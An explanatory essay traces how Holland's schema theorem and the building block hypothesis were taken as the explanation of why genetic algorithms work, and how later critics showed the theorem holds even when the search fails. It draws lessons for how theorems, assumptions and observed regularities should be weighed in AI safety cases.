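# What the failure of early genetic algorithm theory teaches about safety guarantees from theory

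## What is a genetic algorithm, and what does a guarantee from theory consist of?

A genetic algorithm is a computer search method that imitates biological evolution. It keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and breeds the better ones to make the next population, repeating this until it finds a good enough solution or runs out of time. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, devised the method in the 1960s. His 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* offered a mathematical explanation of why it worked, which few people in the field questioned until the late 1980s. Critics then found that the mathematics did not support the explanation, though the algorithms continued to solve problems. This history bears on how much weight a theorem, or a run of good results, should carry in an argument that an AI system is safe.

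### One generation, step by step

Researchers call many methods genetic algorithms, and Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, found no rigorous definition that all of them accept. The theory in dispute mostly concerned the textbook version, which David Goldberg, a student of Holland's, called the simple genetic algorithm. In this version, a candidate solution is a string of 0s and 1s whose meaning depends on the problem. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that has to get from an entrance to an exit. Two bits encode one move (forward, backward, left or right), so a string of 200 bits encodes a route of 100 moves. Each string also has a score for the problem, called its fitness. A route's fitness is higher the closer it ends to the exit.

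Mitchell's textbook works through one generation on a much easier problem. The strings have eight bits, the population has four members, and the fitness of a string is the number of ones in it. The best string is obviously 11111111, so no search is needed, but the small numbers make each step easy to check.

| String | Fitness | Chance of selection at each draw | Expected draws out of four | Actual draws |
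|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 00000110 | 2 | 1/6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B: 11101110 | 6 | 1/2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| C: 00100000 | 1 | 1/12 | 0.33 | 1 |
| D: 00110100 | 3 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 1 |

The program first selects parents at random, with each string's chance proportional to its fitness, as if spinning a roulette wheel on which fitter strings have wider slices. Four spins give two pairs of parents, and in Mitchell's run the pairs are B with D and B with C. String A leaves no offspring, although it is twice as fit as C. This is ordinary bad luck, since four spins from this population miss A nearly half the time.

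The program next applies crossover, which makes new strings by joining parts of two parents. With a set probability (0.7 here), it cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the pieces. Cutting B and D after the first bit gives 10110100 and 01101110. The other pair, B and C, happens not to cross, so the program copies both unchanged.

Mutation then flips each bit with a very small probability, here 0.001. In the example it changes the sixth bit of 10110100 and the first bit of the copy of B. (Mitchell is being generous for the sake of illustration. At that rate, two flips among 32 bits would turn up about once in two thousand generations.)

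Finally, the offspring replace the entire old population. The new members are 10110000, 01101110, 00100000 and a second 01101110, with fitness 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average fitness has risen from 3 to 3.5, although the best old string, with six ones, was lost. A real run repeats the cycle for 50 to 500 generations or more, usually with much longer strings and larger populations.

All of the gain in this generation came from selection. The original strings held 12 ones in total, and the four selected parents (B counted twice) held 16. Crossover left that total unchanged, since swapping pieces between two strings only moves ones around, and the two mutations each removed a one, leaving 14. Crossover also helps in a different example of Goldberg's, set out in TJHSST's classroom page *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*. There the program reads each five-bit string as a binary number and scores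 it by its square. The average fitness rises from 293 to 439 in one generation. Selection alone accounts for a rise to about 420, but crossover also joins pieces of 11000 (24) and 10011 (19) into 11011 (27), a better string than either parent. Two toy populations settle nothing about real problems, but they do show that one can watch a genetic algorithm succeed without knowing which of its parts is responsible, and much of the later dispute was about that question.

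### Who built them, and for what

Holland told Husbands in *An Interview with John Holland* that his interest began with a book he found by chance in the mathematics library around 1955 or 1956, R. A. Fisher's book on the genetics of natural selection. It showed that biological adaptation could be studied mathematically. Colleagues tended to ask why anyone would solve problems by evolution when evolution is so slow, but Holland's students took up the idea. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *John Daniel Bagley* lists a 1967 Michigan dissertation on adaptive systems that use genetic algorithms, with Holland as adviser.

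Others, including Ingo Rechenberg in Germany, were experimenting with artificial evolution in the same years, but they relied on mutation. Holland's combination of a large population with crossover was new, and so was his aim. According to Mitchell, he wanted to develop a formal theory of adaptation in nature and in machines, rather than solve particular engineering problems. The turn towards optimisation, the search for the best value of some function, came largely from his student Kenneth De Jong, whose dissertation appeared in the same year as Holland's book.

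Mitchell's 1995 survey lists practical uses of genetic algorithms, including circuit layout, job scheduling, the prediction of weather and protein structure, and models of economies and immune systems. Holland, in *Genetic Algorithms*, an article for general readers, describes Goldberg's program for running a gas pipeline, which met demand at costs comparable to those of actual practice. The same article describes the design of a jet engine turbine with at least 100 variables and more than 10^387 possible designs. An engineer working alone needed about eight weeks to reach a satisfactory design. With an expert system (a program of hand-written rules), an engineer took less than a day and got twice the improvement. Another engineer then started a genetic algorithm from the expert system's designs and in two days got three times the improvement of the manual version. This is good evidence that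 the method was useful, but weaker evidence about why, since Holland reports no trial of a simpler search method from the same starting designs.

### Theorems, explanations and regularities

By the time genetic algorithms became popular, users had three kinds of reasons to trust them, but did not always distinguish among the three.

One was experience. In the 1975 dissertation *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*, De Jong ran genetic algorithms on a set of test functions chosen for their variety, some with sudden jumps or several peaks. Even the simplest version did better than random search. Two standard optimisation techniques outperformed the genetic algorithms on the smooth, roughly quadratic functions they were designed for, but did worse on the functions with jumps or several peaks. This is an observed regularity, a pattern that holds across many measurements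 whether or not anyone can derive it from a theory. De Jong's results would stand even if every theorem about genetic algorithms were false. But they are evidence only about problems that resemble the test functions, and it is hard to know which new problems do without some idea of why the algorithm succeeded.

A theorem is a different kind of thing. It follows by logic from its assumptions, and no later experiment can overturn it. The roulette wheel provides a small one. Suppose that no fitness is negative, that the average fitness is above zero, and that a program draws parents in proportion to fitness. Then

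expected fitness of a parent = average fitness + (variance of fitness ÷ average fitness).

The variance measures how widely the scores spread, and it is never negative, so the parents are on average at least as fit as the population they come from. For Mitchell's four strings the average is 3 and the variance 3.5, which gives an expected fitness of about 4.17. (The parents in the example averaged 4, slightly under the odds.)

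This result describes only the parents, before crossover and mutation, so it does not explain why genetic algorithms find good turbine designs. It holds even for a problem where every crossover destroys what made the parents good. An explanation of the algorithm's success is a claim about the mechanism that produces that success in actual runs on actual problems. It may draw on theorems, but it always goes beyond them, so an experiment can refute it even though all of those theorems are true.

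Besides his theorems, Holland offered an explanation, which was roughly that the algorithm finds good fragments of solutions and crossover assembles them into better wholes. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, described Holland's account as the most common answer to newcomers who ask why the algorithm should do anything useful. Burjorjee (2008), in *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis*, argues that the trouble lay in Holland's argument, which mixed deduction with speculation without clearly separating them, so that students could reasonably suppose all of it was proved. *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007) contains a similar complaint, that the field treated a hypothesis as an assumption. Both papers are by opponents, which may be a reason to discount them a little. But 35 years after Holland's book, Reeves (2010),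 who recommends the method for practical use, also reported in the handbook chapter *Genetic Algorithms* that how and why genetic algorithms work is "still hotly debated".

### The three parts of a guarantee

People who want assurance about a system usually hope for a guarantee rather than just a regularity. A guarantee is a proved statement that the system has some property whenever certain assumptions hold. Relying on one in practice requires the proved statement, the list of assumptions, and the claim that the real system meets them. Mathematics can show that the property follows from the assumptions, but it cannot establish that a particular machine in a particular place satisfies them.

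Even the small theorem about parents has this structure. The statement is that parents are on average at least as fit as the population. The assumptions are about the scores and how parents are drawn. A user has to look at the program to check whether they hold, and the formula doesn't apply to the many genetic algorithms that select parents by rank or some other rule. A user who checks all this could still be disappointed, because the theorem is only about parents and doesn't guarantee the good solutions the user wanted.

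One guarantee that people do rely on is the machine-checked proof for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may touch. The proof shows that the kernel's code does what its specification requires and nothing else. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The group is also unusually frank about its assumptions. Those listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, roughly 1,200 lines that start the kernel up, and the hardware itself. The proof does not cover what the kernel will do if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

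One assumption on the list is known to be false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the formal model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers acknowledge that it does not, because a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. A reader who saw the theorem without this assumption would overestimate what had been proved.

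The seL4 kernel's record in use also clearly illustrates that proof can be extremely reliable within its assumptions, and that problems tend to come from outside them. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and deployment. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and the code that deals with hardware. This is the developers' own account, and it covers only one kernel.

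Some researchers would like guarantees of this type for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines such a guarantee in terms of a safety specification, a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave) and a verifier that uses both to produce the guarantee. The proof holds relative to the world model, and whether the world behaves like that model is again a separate claim.

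The distinctions matter for AI because developers now offer safety arguments for systems whose success no accepted theory explains. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Such an argument can draw on theorems, explanations and observed regularities, and much of the genetic algorithm field confused the three. The parallel with AI safety is an inference from that history, since Holland's critics were not writing about it.

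In 1975 Holland published the theory and De Jong published the experiments. Goldberg's 1989 textbook, *Genetic Algorithms in Search, Optimization, and Machine Learning*, introduced both to many readers, and by about 1990 the method had suddenly become popular. In the early 1990s several researchers began to rebuild the mathematics from scratch, while Holland and two colleagues tested the theory's explanation on problems designed to suit it and found that simpler methods did better. In the 2000s Holland and Goldberg published defences and critics answered them. According to Burjorjee, most practitioners continued to follow the old explanation.

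## What did the schema theorem and the building block hypothesis say?

Holland's explanation of why genetic algorithms work combined a theorem with a hypothesis. The schema theorem sets a lower limit on how many copies of a good fragment to expect in the next generation. The building block hypothesis holds that the algorithms succeed by finding such fragments and combining them into larger, fitter ones. The hypothesis had no proof, whereas the theorem has a short one that anyone with a little probability theory can check.

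### Fragments of a solution

Holland called a fragment a schema (plural schemata). A schema is a pattern of 0s, 1s and asterisks, where an asterisk can be either value. For example, `1**0*` stands for the eight five-bit strings that have a 1 in the first position and a 0 in the fourth, such as 10000 and 11101.

The theorem uses two measurements of a schema, which White (2014) defines in *An Overview of Schema Theory*. The order is the number of fixed positions, and the defining length is the distance from the first fixed position to the last. So `1**0*` has order 2 and defining length 3 (4 minus 1). The defining length is also the number of places where a single cut would separate the first and last fixed positions. Whitley compares two order-2 schemata for 12-bit strings, `11**********` and `1**********1`. Crossover can cut a 12-bit string in 11 places. Only one of these cuts separates the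 two adjacent 1s, but all 11 separate the 1s at opposite ends.

A string of L bits matches 2^L schemata, because each position in a schema can hold either the string's value or an asterisk. A 20-bit string matches more than a million. Scoring one string therefore gives a little evidence about every schema it matches, which Holland called implicit parallelism.

The fitness of a schema is the average fitness of the strings in the current population that match it. In Mitchell's population of four, the strings B (11101110, fitness 6) and D (00110100, fitness 3) match `**1**1**`, so that schema has a fitness of 4.5, compared with an average of 3 for the whole population. The program never calculates the 4.5, because it only scores and copies whole strings. Theorists use schemata to describe the effect of that scoring and copying.

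### Deriving the theorem

The theorem follows one schema, H, through one generation of the simple genetic algorithm. Let m be the number of strings that match H now, f(H) the fitness of the schema, and F the average fitness of the population.

The program first selects parents by spinning the roulette wheel N times. On each spin, the chance of picking a match is the total fitness of the matching strings, m × f(H), divided by the total fitness of all N strings, N × F. Multiplying this chance by N spins gives the expected number of matching parents, m × f(H)/F. For `**1**1**` this is 2 × 4.5/3 = 3. In Mitchell's run the program did pick three, B twice and D once.

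Crossover can then break the pattern. A string of L bits can be cut in L − 1 places, and the pattern's defining length, d(H), is the number of those places that lie inside it. If a pair of parents crosses with probability pc, the chance of a cut inside the pattern is pc × d(H)/(L − 1), which in the example is 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. The theorem uses the worst case, in which every such cut destroys the pattern, so at least 70% of the copies should survive.

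The last risk to a schema is mutation. If mutation flips each bit with probability pm, all of the schema's fixed bits stay unchanged with probability (1 − pm)^o(H), where o(H) is the schema's order. At low mutation rates, the chance that mutation disrupts the schema is very close to o(H) × pm. For two fixed bits and a rate of 0.001, that is about 0.2%.

Multiplying these factors together gives the schema theorem:

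expected matches in the next generation ≥ m × f(H)/F × [1 − pc × d(H)/(L − 1)] × (1 − pm)^o(H)

For Mitchell's population the right-hand side is 3 × 0.7 × 0.998, or about 2.1. The actual new population contains two matches, both copies of 01101110. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the average over many repetitions of the same generation, so any single run can come out higher or lower.

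The result is only a lower bound because the derivation counts losses and ignores gains. Whitley gives examples with the schema `11*****`. If 1110101 crosses with 1000000 and the cut falls between the first two bits, one child still begins with 11, because the partner supplies the missing 1. Crossing 1000000 with 0100000 at the same place produces a match from two parents that do not match. Mutation can also complete a pattern by chance. In Mitchell's run, B and D both match `**1**1**`, so no cut could have removed the pattern from their children, but the theorem still allows for a loss.

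### The bound in numbers

Suppose the strings have 21 bits, which leaves 20 places where crossover can cut them. A schema of order 2 has 10 copies and a fitness 1.2 times the population's average. The crossover probability is 0.7 and the mutation rate is 0.001. The bound depends heavily on how far apart the schema's two fixed positions are.

| Step | Defining length 2 | Defining length 15 |
|---|---|---|
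| Copies now | 10 | 10 |
| Expected after selection | 12 | 12 |
| Share that survives crossover, at least | 0.93 | 0.475 |
| Expected after crossover, at least | 11.16 | 5.70 |
| Expected after mutation, at least | 11.14 | 5.69 |

The compact schema's bound of 11.1 exceeds its current count of 10, so growth is guaranteed, but only in the expected count. In a population of 100, if the true expectation is close to the bound, chance will keep the count from rising in roughly two runs out of five. The schema is fitter than average in the present population, but the bound does not imply that it belongs to the best solution.

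The 5.7 for the spread-out schema is only a lower bound on the expected count, though it is easier to misread as a forecast of decline. The true figure depends on the rest of the population. Suppose again that there are 100 strings, and that none of the other 90 has either of the two fixed bits. The expected count is then about 6.5, so the schema is likely to shrink. Now suppose that half of the selected parents have the first fixed bit and half have the second. When a cut falls between the two positions, a child takes one bit from each parent, and it matches a quarter of the time. This adds about 13 matches, and the expected count is about 19. The schema is now expected to nearly double, although its 10 starting copies, fitness ratio and bound are unchanged.

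With these settings, the theorem guarantees growth only for schemata with defining lengths of up to 4. In *The Building Block Fallacy*, Thornton (1999) put the limit at just under 20 for 100-bit strings with the same fitness ratio, if every pair of parents undergoes crossover, though the formula gives 16. Either way, the guarantee covers only fairly compact schemata.

Goldberg's textbook, as Thornton quotes it, stated the theorem in words: "short, low-order, above-average schemata receive exponentially increasing trials in subsequent generations." In the example, growth by a factor of 1.11 per generation would turn 10 copies into about 29 after ten generations. That requires the schema to remain 1.2 times as fit as the average throughout, which the inequality does not guarantee. Holland (1989), in *Searching Nonlinear Functions for High Values*, acknowledged that this advantage would not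 last. As good schemata spread, they raise the population's average fitness, so their advantage shrinks and their growth slows.

### From the theorem to the hypothesis

Goldberg's textbook called short, low-order, highly fit schemata building blocks, and compared the genetic algorithm to a child building a fortress out of simple wooden blocks. In this account, the algorithm samples these schemata and recombines them into strings that may be even fitter, so it doesn't have to try every combination of bits. Holland's book, reissued in 1992, supported the same account. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) cites both books for the building block hypothesis and states it as the claim that crossover discovers good higher-order schemata by combining good low-order ones. These larger schemata can then serve as building blocks themselves.

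*A natural approach to studying schema processing* (Fletcher and Wennekers, 2017) sets out the reasoning behind the building block hypothesis. Building blocks are likely to have offspring because their fitness is above average. Mutation seldom damages them because their order is low, and crossover seldom does because their defining length is short. They therefore tend to survive, and the algorithm combines them in later generations.

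The theorem supports all of this argument except the last clause. It implies that compact, above-average schemata can be expected to multiply, but the hypothesis also requires them to combine into something fitter than the parts. White points out that the theorem does not directly support the hypothesis, since it does not describe how building blocks contribute to a final solution. Crossover is supposed to combine the building blocks, but Mitchell and colleagues observe that it appears in the theorem only as something that slows the spread of good schemata.

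The missing step is partly a claim about the problems themselves. Burjorjee later spelled out what the hypothesis has to assume about them. Many short schemata must have above-average fitness, and small groups of them must commonly do better together than apart, at each level of assembly. Good blocks must also rarely spoil one another. The derivation of the schema theorem gives no evidence about whether the problems people bring to genetic algorithms meet these assumptions.

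Holland knew that this step was not a theorem. In the 1989 paper he described the idea that good structures are made of good building blocks as a heuristic, and said that relying on it amounted to a "conjecture" about which combinations would prove useful. He wrote that the conjecture might be untrue for many combinations, but only had to be true occasionally for the search to improve. This claim is more modest than the one many readers took away. It is also hard to disagree with, but an occasional success would not show that combining blocks is the main reason genetic algorithms work.

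A calculation in the same paper shows why Holland expected so much from crossover. In its example, a string already contains a good schema with 16 fixed bits, and a better schema requires eight more, of which about four will be right by chance. Every intermediate pattern is worse than the starting one, so mutation has to correct the other four bits at once. The mutation rate also has to be low enough for good schemata to survive copying. Mutation therefore takes billions of tries on average, while crossover takes at most about 62,000 tries to find a partner with all eight bits and cut at exactly the right place.

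This difference would matter a great deal on problems of this shape. But it depends on the region of poor solutions between the two schemata. If the intermediate patterns were no worse than the starting one, mutation could correct the four bits one at a time, and most of crossover's advantage would disappear. Holland's calculation shows what crossover can do for a problem with the right structure, but it doesn't show how often real problems have that structure.

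A further difficulty is that combined blocks are usually longer than their parts, so the theorem's lower bound on their survival is weaker. Holland answered that by the time two blocks meet, each should be common in the population. Both parents will then often have the same blocks, and a cut will only exchange identical pieces. This is plausible, and the lower bound leaves this effect out. But it relies on the blocks having already spread, and Holland gave only a qualitative argument for it.

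### A vague version and a strong one

Critics and defenders of the hypothesis were not always discussing the same claim. White separates two versions. The first, which he calls the building block hypothesis, is "Good genetic algorithms combine building blocks to form better solutions." He considers this vague enough that some interpretations of it may be true. The second, which he calls the static building block hypothesis, makes a definite prediction. If all possible strings are divided into classes by their values at some chosen positions, a genetic algorithm should converge to the class with the highest average fitness, where the average covers every possible string in the class and not just those in the population.

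A small example shows how this prediction can fail. Suppose the strings have three bits, 111 scores 10, the other three strings that begin with 1 score 0, and the four strings that begin with 0 score 4 each. The average is 2.5 for `1**` and 4 for `0**`, so the static version predicts the population will end up with strings that begin with 0. But in a large random population, one round of selection eliminates the strings that score 0. The only remaining string that begins with 1 is 111, so the average fitness of `1**` in the population rises to 10. Under selection alone, copies of 111 outnumber all the other strings combined after two rounds.

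The schema theorem still holds in this example because it uses the fitness observed in the current population. In *Potholes on the Royal Road* (2001), Belding calls it a common misconception that each schema has one true fitness, which the population estimates. A schema can be a building block in one population but not in another, even when the problem is the same.

White thinks the static version is far too strong, and he cites several experimental studies that count against it. He also says that critics have sometimes attacked it under the name of the building block hypothesis, which is unfair to people who never held the strong version. The weaker version is too vague, because it does not specify which genetic algorithms are good ones or how much of their improvement has to come from combining blocks. If a run fails, a defender can always say that the algorithm was not a good one. White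 proposed modeling the algorithm as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how the population changes over time, so that mathematicians could give the hypothesis a precise meaning and then prove or refute it. According to Belding, as late as 2001 no theory specified in detail the conditions under which the hypothesis would hold.

### Why people believed it

Holland's 1975 book reported no experiments to support the claim that genetic algorithms assemble building blocks efficiently. *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* describes this absence as conspicuous, since simple tests that take little effort to run are easy to think of. According to the paper, the algorithm escaped obscurity because it turned out to be useful.

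There was good evidence that genetic algorithms were useful. Holland's students had been applying versions of the algorithm since 1970, usually with better results than random search, and De Jong's tests also supported its usefulness. Burjorjee quotes De Jong's later recollection that the early studies suggested a robust method, "surprisingly effective as a global search heuristic." The number of applications then grew. Srinivas and Patnaik (1994) mention music generation, chip design and strategy planning in their survey *Genetic Algorithms*, and by then the field had three biennial conferences and a new journal.

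Holland's was the obvious explanation for all this, and success in applications then began to count as evidence for it. Goldberg wrote in his textbook that the hypothesis "has held up in many different problem domains", and as support he listed kinds of problems that genetic algorithms had solved. *Towards a Sound Theory* rightly calls the passage confused. To learn whether combining building blocks was responsible for a success, a researcher would have to follow the blocks through a run, or compare the algorithm with a method that cannot combine them. Whitley mentions that several experimenters had found search with mutation and no crossover to be fairly robust, so the algorithm might have done well without crossover.

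The idea was also attractive in itself. Holland connected it with the work of Herbert Simon, who had argued that complex systems evolve much more easily when they are made of stable parts that are themselves made of smaller parts. Engineers design machines in much the same way, so it was natural to think that evolution did something similar. *Towards a Sound Theory* lists this aesthetic appeal and the endorsement of Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, among the reasons why most of the field accepted the hypothesis so readily.

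Burjorjee thought Holland's argument confused proof with speculation, and the way the theory was presented added to the confusion. Holland and Whitley both called the schema theorem the fundamental theorem of genetic algorithms, although it gives a bound for only one generation. Burjorjee adds that Goldberg's textbook and the 1992 edition of Holland's book presented the building block hypothesis in an assertive tone.

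The theory also influenced how people built genetic algorithms. Holland used the schema theorem to argue informally that a binary encoding is best, although critics later made convincing cases for larger alphabets on some problems. Fletcher and Wennekers report that people most often used the building block hypothesis in practice to choose encodings that let crossover combine blocks meaningfully. Whitley explains that a strict reading of the theorem implies designers should avoid crossover with many cuts and keep mutation to a minimum, using it mainly to restore bits that the population has lost. This advice is reasonable if preserving schemata matters most, but the formula behind it leaves out the schemata that crossover and mutation create.

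Holland published two rather different assessments in 1992. According to *Towards a Sound Theory*, the new edition of his book endorsed the hypothesis without qualification. In their paper, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland discussed a "folk theorem" that genetic algorithms will outperform hill climbers and other common methods on a wide range of difficult problems because crossover combines partial solutions. (A hill climber changes one solution a little at a time and keeps any change that does not make it worse.) They wrote that this belief had no firm theoretical grounding and set out to test it.

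## Why does the schema theorem not explain why genetic algorithms work?

The schema theorem is true, but it concerns how often a pattern occurs in the population. People use genetic algorithms to find better solutions than the ones they have, and whether a spreading pattern helps with that depends on facts about the problem that the theorem doesn't include. Several researchers raised similar objections around the time genetic algorithms became popular. Grefenstette and Baker (1989), in *How Genetic Algorithms Work*, critically examined Holland's notion of implicit parallelism. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, reviewed the objections and worked out what form a theorem about performance would have to take.

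The researcher Heinz Mühlenbein, quoted by Altenberg, called the theorem "almost a tautology, only describing proportional selection". The derivation supports this, since most of it only restates that roulette-wheel selection copies fitter strings, and therefore the patterns in them, more often. The theorem does not show how crossover could build better strings from good ones, which is what Holland most wanted to explain.

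The schema theorem holds just as well when the algorithm is useless. This is a more serious fault than being close to a tautology, since plenty of useful mathematics follows almost directly from its definitions.

### True even when the search fails

Radcliffe (1992) made this point in *Non-Linear Genetic Representations* by considering how a programmer encodes a problem. Suppose there are 16 possible solutions, and the programmer labels each with a different four-bit string. There are about 21 trillion ways to assign the labels, and the schema theorem holds for all of them. If the programmer assigns them at random, two solutions whose strings share a pattern have nothing else in common, so the fitness of a schema's current members is a very poor guide to the fitness of its other members. A genetic algorithm then cannot be expected to do better than random search, and neither can any other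 method that has access only to the labels. People had used the theorem to argue that genetic algorithms do better than random search. But the theorem holds whether or not they do better with a given encoding, so it cannot explain why they do better with some encodings than others.

Even a sensible encoding may have schemata that do not match the groups of solutions with similar fitness. Radcliffe's example is the ordinary binary code for the numbers 0 to 15. The codes for 7 and 8 are 0111 and 1000, which differ in every position, so the only schema that contains both is `****`, which contains all 16 numbers. It is also the only schema that contains all the multiples of three. If neighbouring numbers tend to have similar fitness, or if multiples of three are especially good, no schema picks out the relevant group. Only 81 of the 65,536 possible sets of four-bit strings are schemata.

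The schema theorem is not specific to schemata. Radcliffe (1991), in *Equivalence Class Analysis of Genetic Algorithms*, had already shown that the same inequality applies to any set of strings, as long as one correctly calculates how often crossover and mutation remove a string's offspring from the set. Michael Vose reached the same result independently. This undermines a popular argument for binary encodings, that they maximise the number of schemata each string belongs to. When all possible sets are counted, each string belongs to half of them under any encoding, so binary encodings lose this advantage.

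Belding partly answers this last objection. Crossover tends to preserve short schemata but would quickly scatter the members of an arbitrary set, so there is some reason to single out schemata when studying algorithms that use crossover. This is correct, but it shows only that the children of a schema's members will often belong to the schema too. Those children also have to be good for the search to benefit. Radcliffe wrote in the 1991 paper that the information in the population can guide the search only if the members of a schema have correlated performance.

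### A needle in a haystack

Altenberg's main example is a problem in which one string, the needle, has a high fitness and all the others have the same low fitness. Suppose a population of 100 20-bit strings already contains the needle. The needle has a fitness of 10 and the other 99 strings have a fitness of 1, so the average is 1.09. If 25 of the strings, including the needle, begin with the bits 11, the average fitness of those 25 is (10 + 24)/25 = 1.36.

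The schema for strings that begin with 11 is therefore short, low-order and fitter than average, as Goldberg's definition of a building block requires. If the crossover probability is 0.7 and there is no mutation, the theorem gives

expected matches in the next generation ≥ 25 × 1.36/1.09 × (1 − 0.7 × 1/19) ≈ 30.

The guaranteed growth no longer looks like progress once one checks which strings cause it. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the 99 unfit strings are otherwise random.

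| Stage | Strings that begin with 11 | Copies of the needle | Unfit strings that begin with 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| Expected after selection | 31.2 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| Expected after crossover | about 31 | about 4 | about 27 |

All of the growth under selection comes from extra copies of the needle, while the number of unfit strings that begin with 11 falls. Crossover then breaks up more than half of the copies, and the pieces end up in strings with a fitness of 1. Since the needle was the only fit string and had already been found, every new string that crossover makes is unfit. The growth also doesn't depend on the strings sharing a schema. Any 25 strings that include the needle, even if the other 24 are chosen at random, have the same average fitness of 1.36, and selection would also raise their expected number to 31.2.

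Suppose the algorithm still has something to find, because one more string, which is not in the population, has a fitness of 20 and is equally likely to be anywhere. The algorithm places about 31% of its strings in the quarter of the search space that begins with 11. This helps if the hidden string begins with 11, but there is a three in four chance that it doesn't, so on average the bias gives no advantage over random sampling. The algorithm is somewhat less likely to find the string than random sampling is, because many of the children are copies of strings it has already scored.

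People often described the theorem as showing that a genetic algorithm concentrates its search on promising regions. Altenberg objects that calling these regions "promising" assumes that members of an above-average schema tend to have above-average offspring. This is true for some problems, such as Mitchell's example in which fitness is the number of ones in a string. Crossover leaves the parents' total number of ones unchanged, so fit parents have fit children. But the schema theorem also holds for the needle problem, where fit parents almost never have fit children unless the child is a copy.

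### Measuring the right quantity

To find out what good performance does require, Altenberg used a result that George Price published in 1970 for the study of natural selection. Price's theorem applies to any property that one can measure in each individual, such as height, or the number of ones in a string. It divides the average in the next generation into two parts:

next average = average if fitness had no effect on who reproduces + covariance between parents' fitness and the property in their offspring.

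Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is positive if fitter parents tend to have offspring with more of the property, negative if they tend to have offspring with less, and zero if there is no such tendency. For a pair of parents, "fitness" means the product of their two fitnesses, each divided by the population's average. If offspring are exact copies of their parents and the property is fitness itself, the covariance equals the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. This is the theorem about roulette-wheel parents from the start of the report, so it is a special case of Price's theorem.

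Price's theorem is no deeper than the schema theorem. Altenberg proves it by substituting definitions into one another. It is useful because the user can choose what to measure, and Altenberg derives two quite different results by measuring two different things.

The schema theorem comes from scoring each string 1 if it matches the schema and 0 if it does not. The average of these scores is the proportion of the population that matches. In the needle example, this proportion is 0.25, and the covariance between matching the schema and fitness is about 0.062, so selection raises the expected proportion to 0.312. Holland's lower bound then follows from assuming that crossover does as much damage as it can.

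For a result about performance, Altenberg instead scores a string 1 if its fitness is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. The average is now the proportion of the population above the threshold. Price's theorem, after some rearrangement, gives this proportion in the next generation as the sum of three terms:

- the chance that random search would produce a string above the threshold;
- the average advantage over random search that offspring would have if fitness had no effect on who reproduces;
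- an extra advantage (or disadvantage) from selection, which depends on how strongly the parents' fitness predicts their offspring's advantage, and on how much fitness varies among parents.

The algorithm does better than random search only if the last two terms add up to more than zero. Altenberg summarises this as requiring a correlation between the fitness of parents and their chance of producing very fit offspring. The formula is slightly more permissive, since a crossover operator that suited the problem exceptionally well could make the second term positive without help from selection. Either way, the operators have to fit the problem, and Altenberg describes this fit as "knowledge" of the fitness function and considers it the source of a genetic algorithm's power.

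The threshold also matters, because the formula counts copies. With a threshold of 5 in the needle example, the algorithm appears to beat random search easily, but only because it has kept copies of a string it already had. Setting the threshold at the best fitness found so far avoids this. Altenberg had earlier proposed a similar standard, the ability to produce individuals fitter than any that already exist.

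Both results have the same proof and differ only in the property that the user measures. The two covariances are independent, so conditions that make schemata spread need not increase the number of very fit strings. Altenberg gives a second example, in which the fitness of every string is an independent random draw from a distribution that occasionally produces enormous values. Some schemata will be above average in any population, and they will spread as the theorem requires, but the algorithm is only doing random search.

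Schemata do not appear in the performance formula when it covers every kind of operator, but they return when Altenberg applies it to crossover. Each possible cut divides a string into two parts, and each part corresponds to a schema. The proportion of very fit strings tends to rise if strings made of two fit parts are especially likely to be very fit. A further term corrects for combinations that are already more or less common than chance would make them. Altenberg calls this the "missing" schema theorem and offers it as a quantitative version of the building block hypothesis. For 20-bit strings and a single cut, it involves about 2.1 million schemata, whereas crossover that can take each bit from either parent would involve about 3.5 billion. Even this theorem only describes what a problem must be like for crossover to help, and one would have to examine real problems to learn how many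 are like that.

### One generation at a time

Like the schema theorem, the performance results cover a single generation. Altenberg calls them all local because their terms depend on the population's current composition and change as the population evolves.

The needle example shows how badly wrong a forecast based on one generation's growth can be. In a population with the same starting proportions as before, but large enough that chance has little effect, and without crossover, the proportion of strings that begin with 11 grows by a factor of 1.25 in the first generation. If that rate continued, the proportion would reach about 61% after four generations. It actually reaches 99%, because the growth factors are 1.25, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.07. The schema's relative advantage increases as copies of the needle make up more of its members, then nearly disappears once they make up almost the whole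 population. Belding therefore limits the claim of exponential growth to short schemata whose observed fitness is consistently above average.

### What the hypothesis needs beyond the theorem

The building block hypothesis therefore requires a claim about the problems people give to genetic algorithms. Burjorjee argues that every explanation of the algorithm's success combines an assumption about how fitness is commonly distributed among strings with an account of how the algorithm exploits that distribution. If the assumption is wrong, the account does little to explain the algorithm's success.

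According to Burjorjee, the building block hypothesis assumes that good short schemata are abundant and usually combine well at every level. A schema is good in this sense only if a random sample of its members is likely to have higher average fitness than a random sample of all strings. The schema in the needle example does not qualify, because a random sample of strings that begin with 11 would almost never include the needle.

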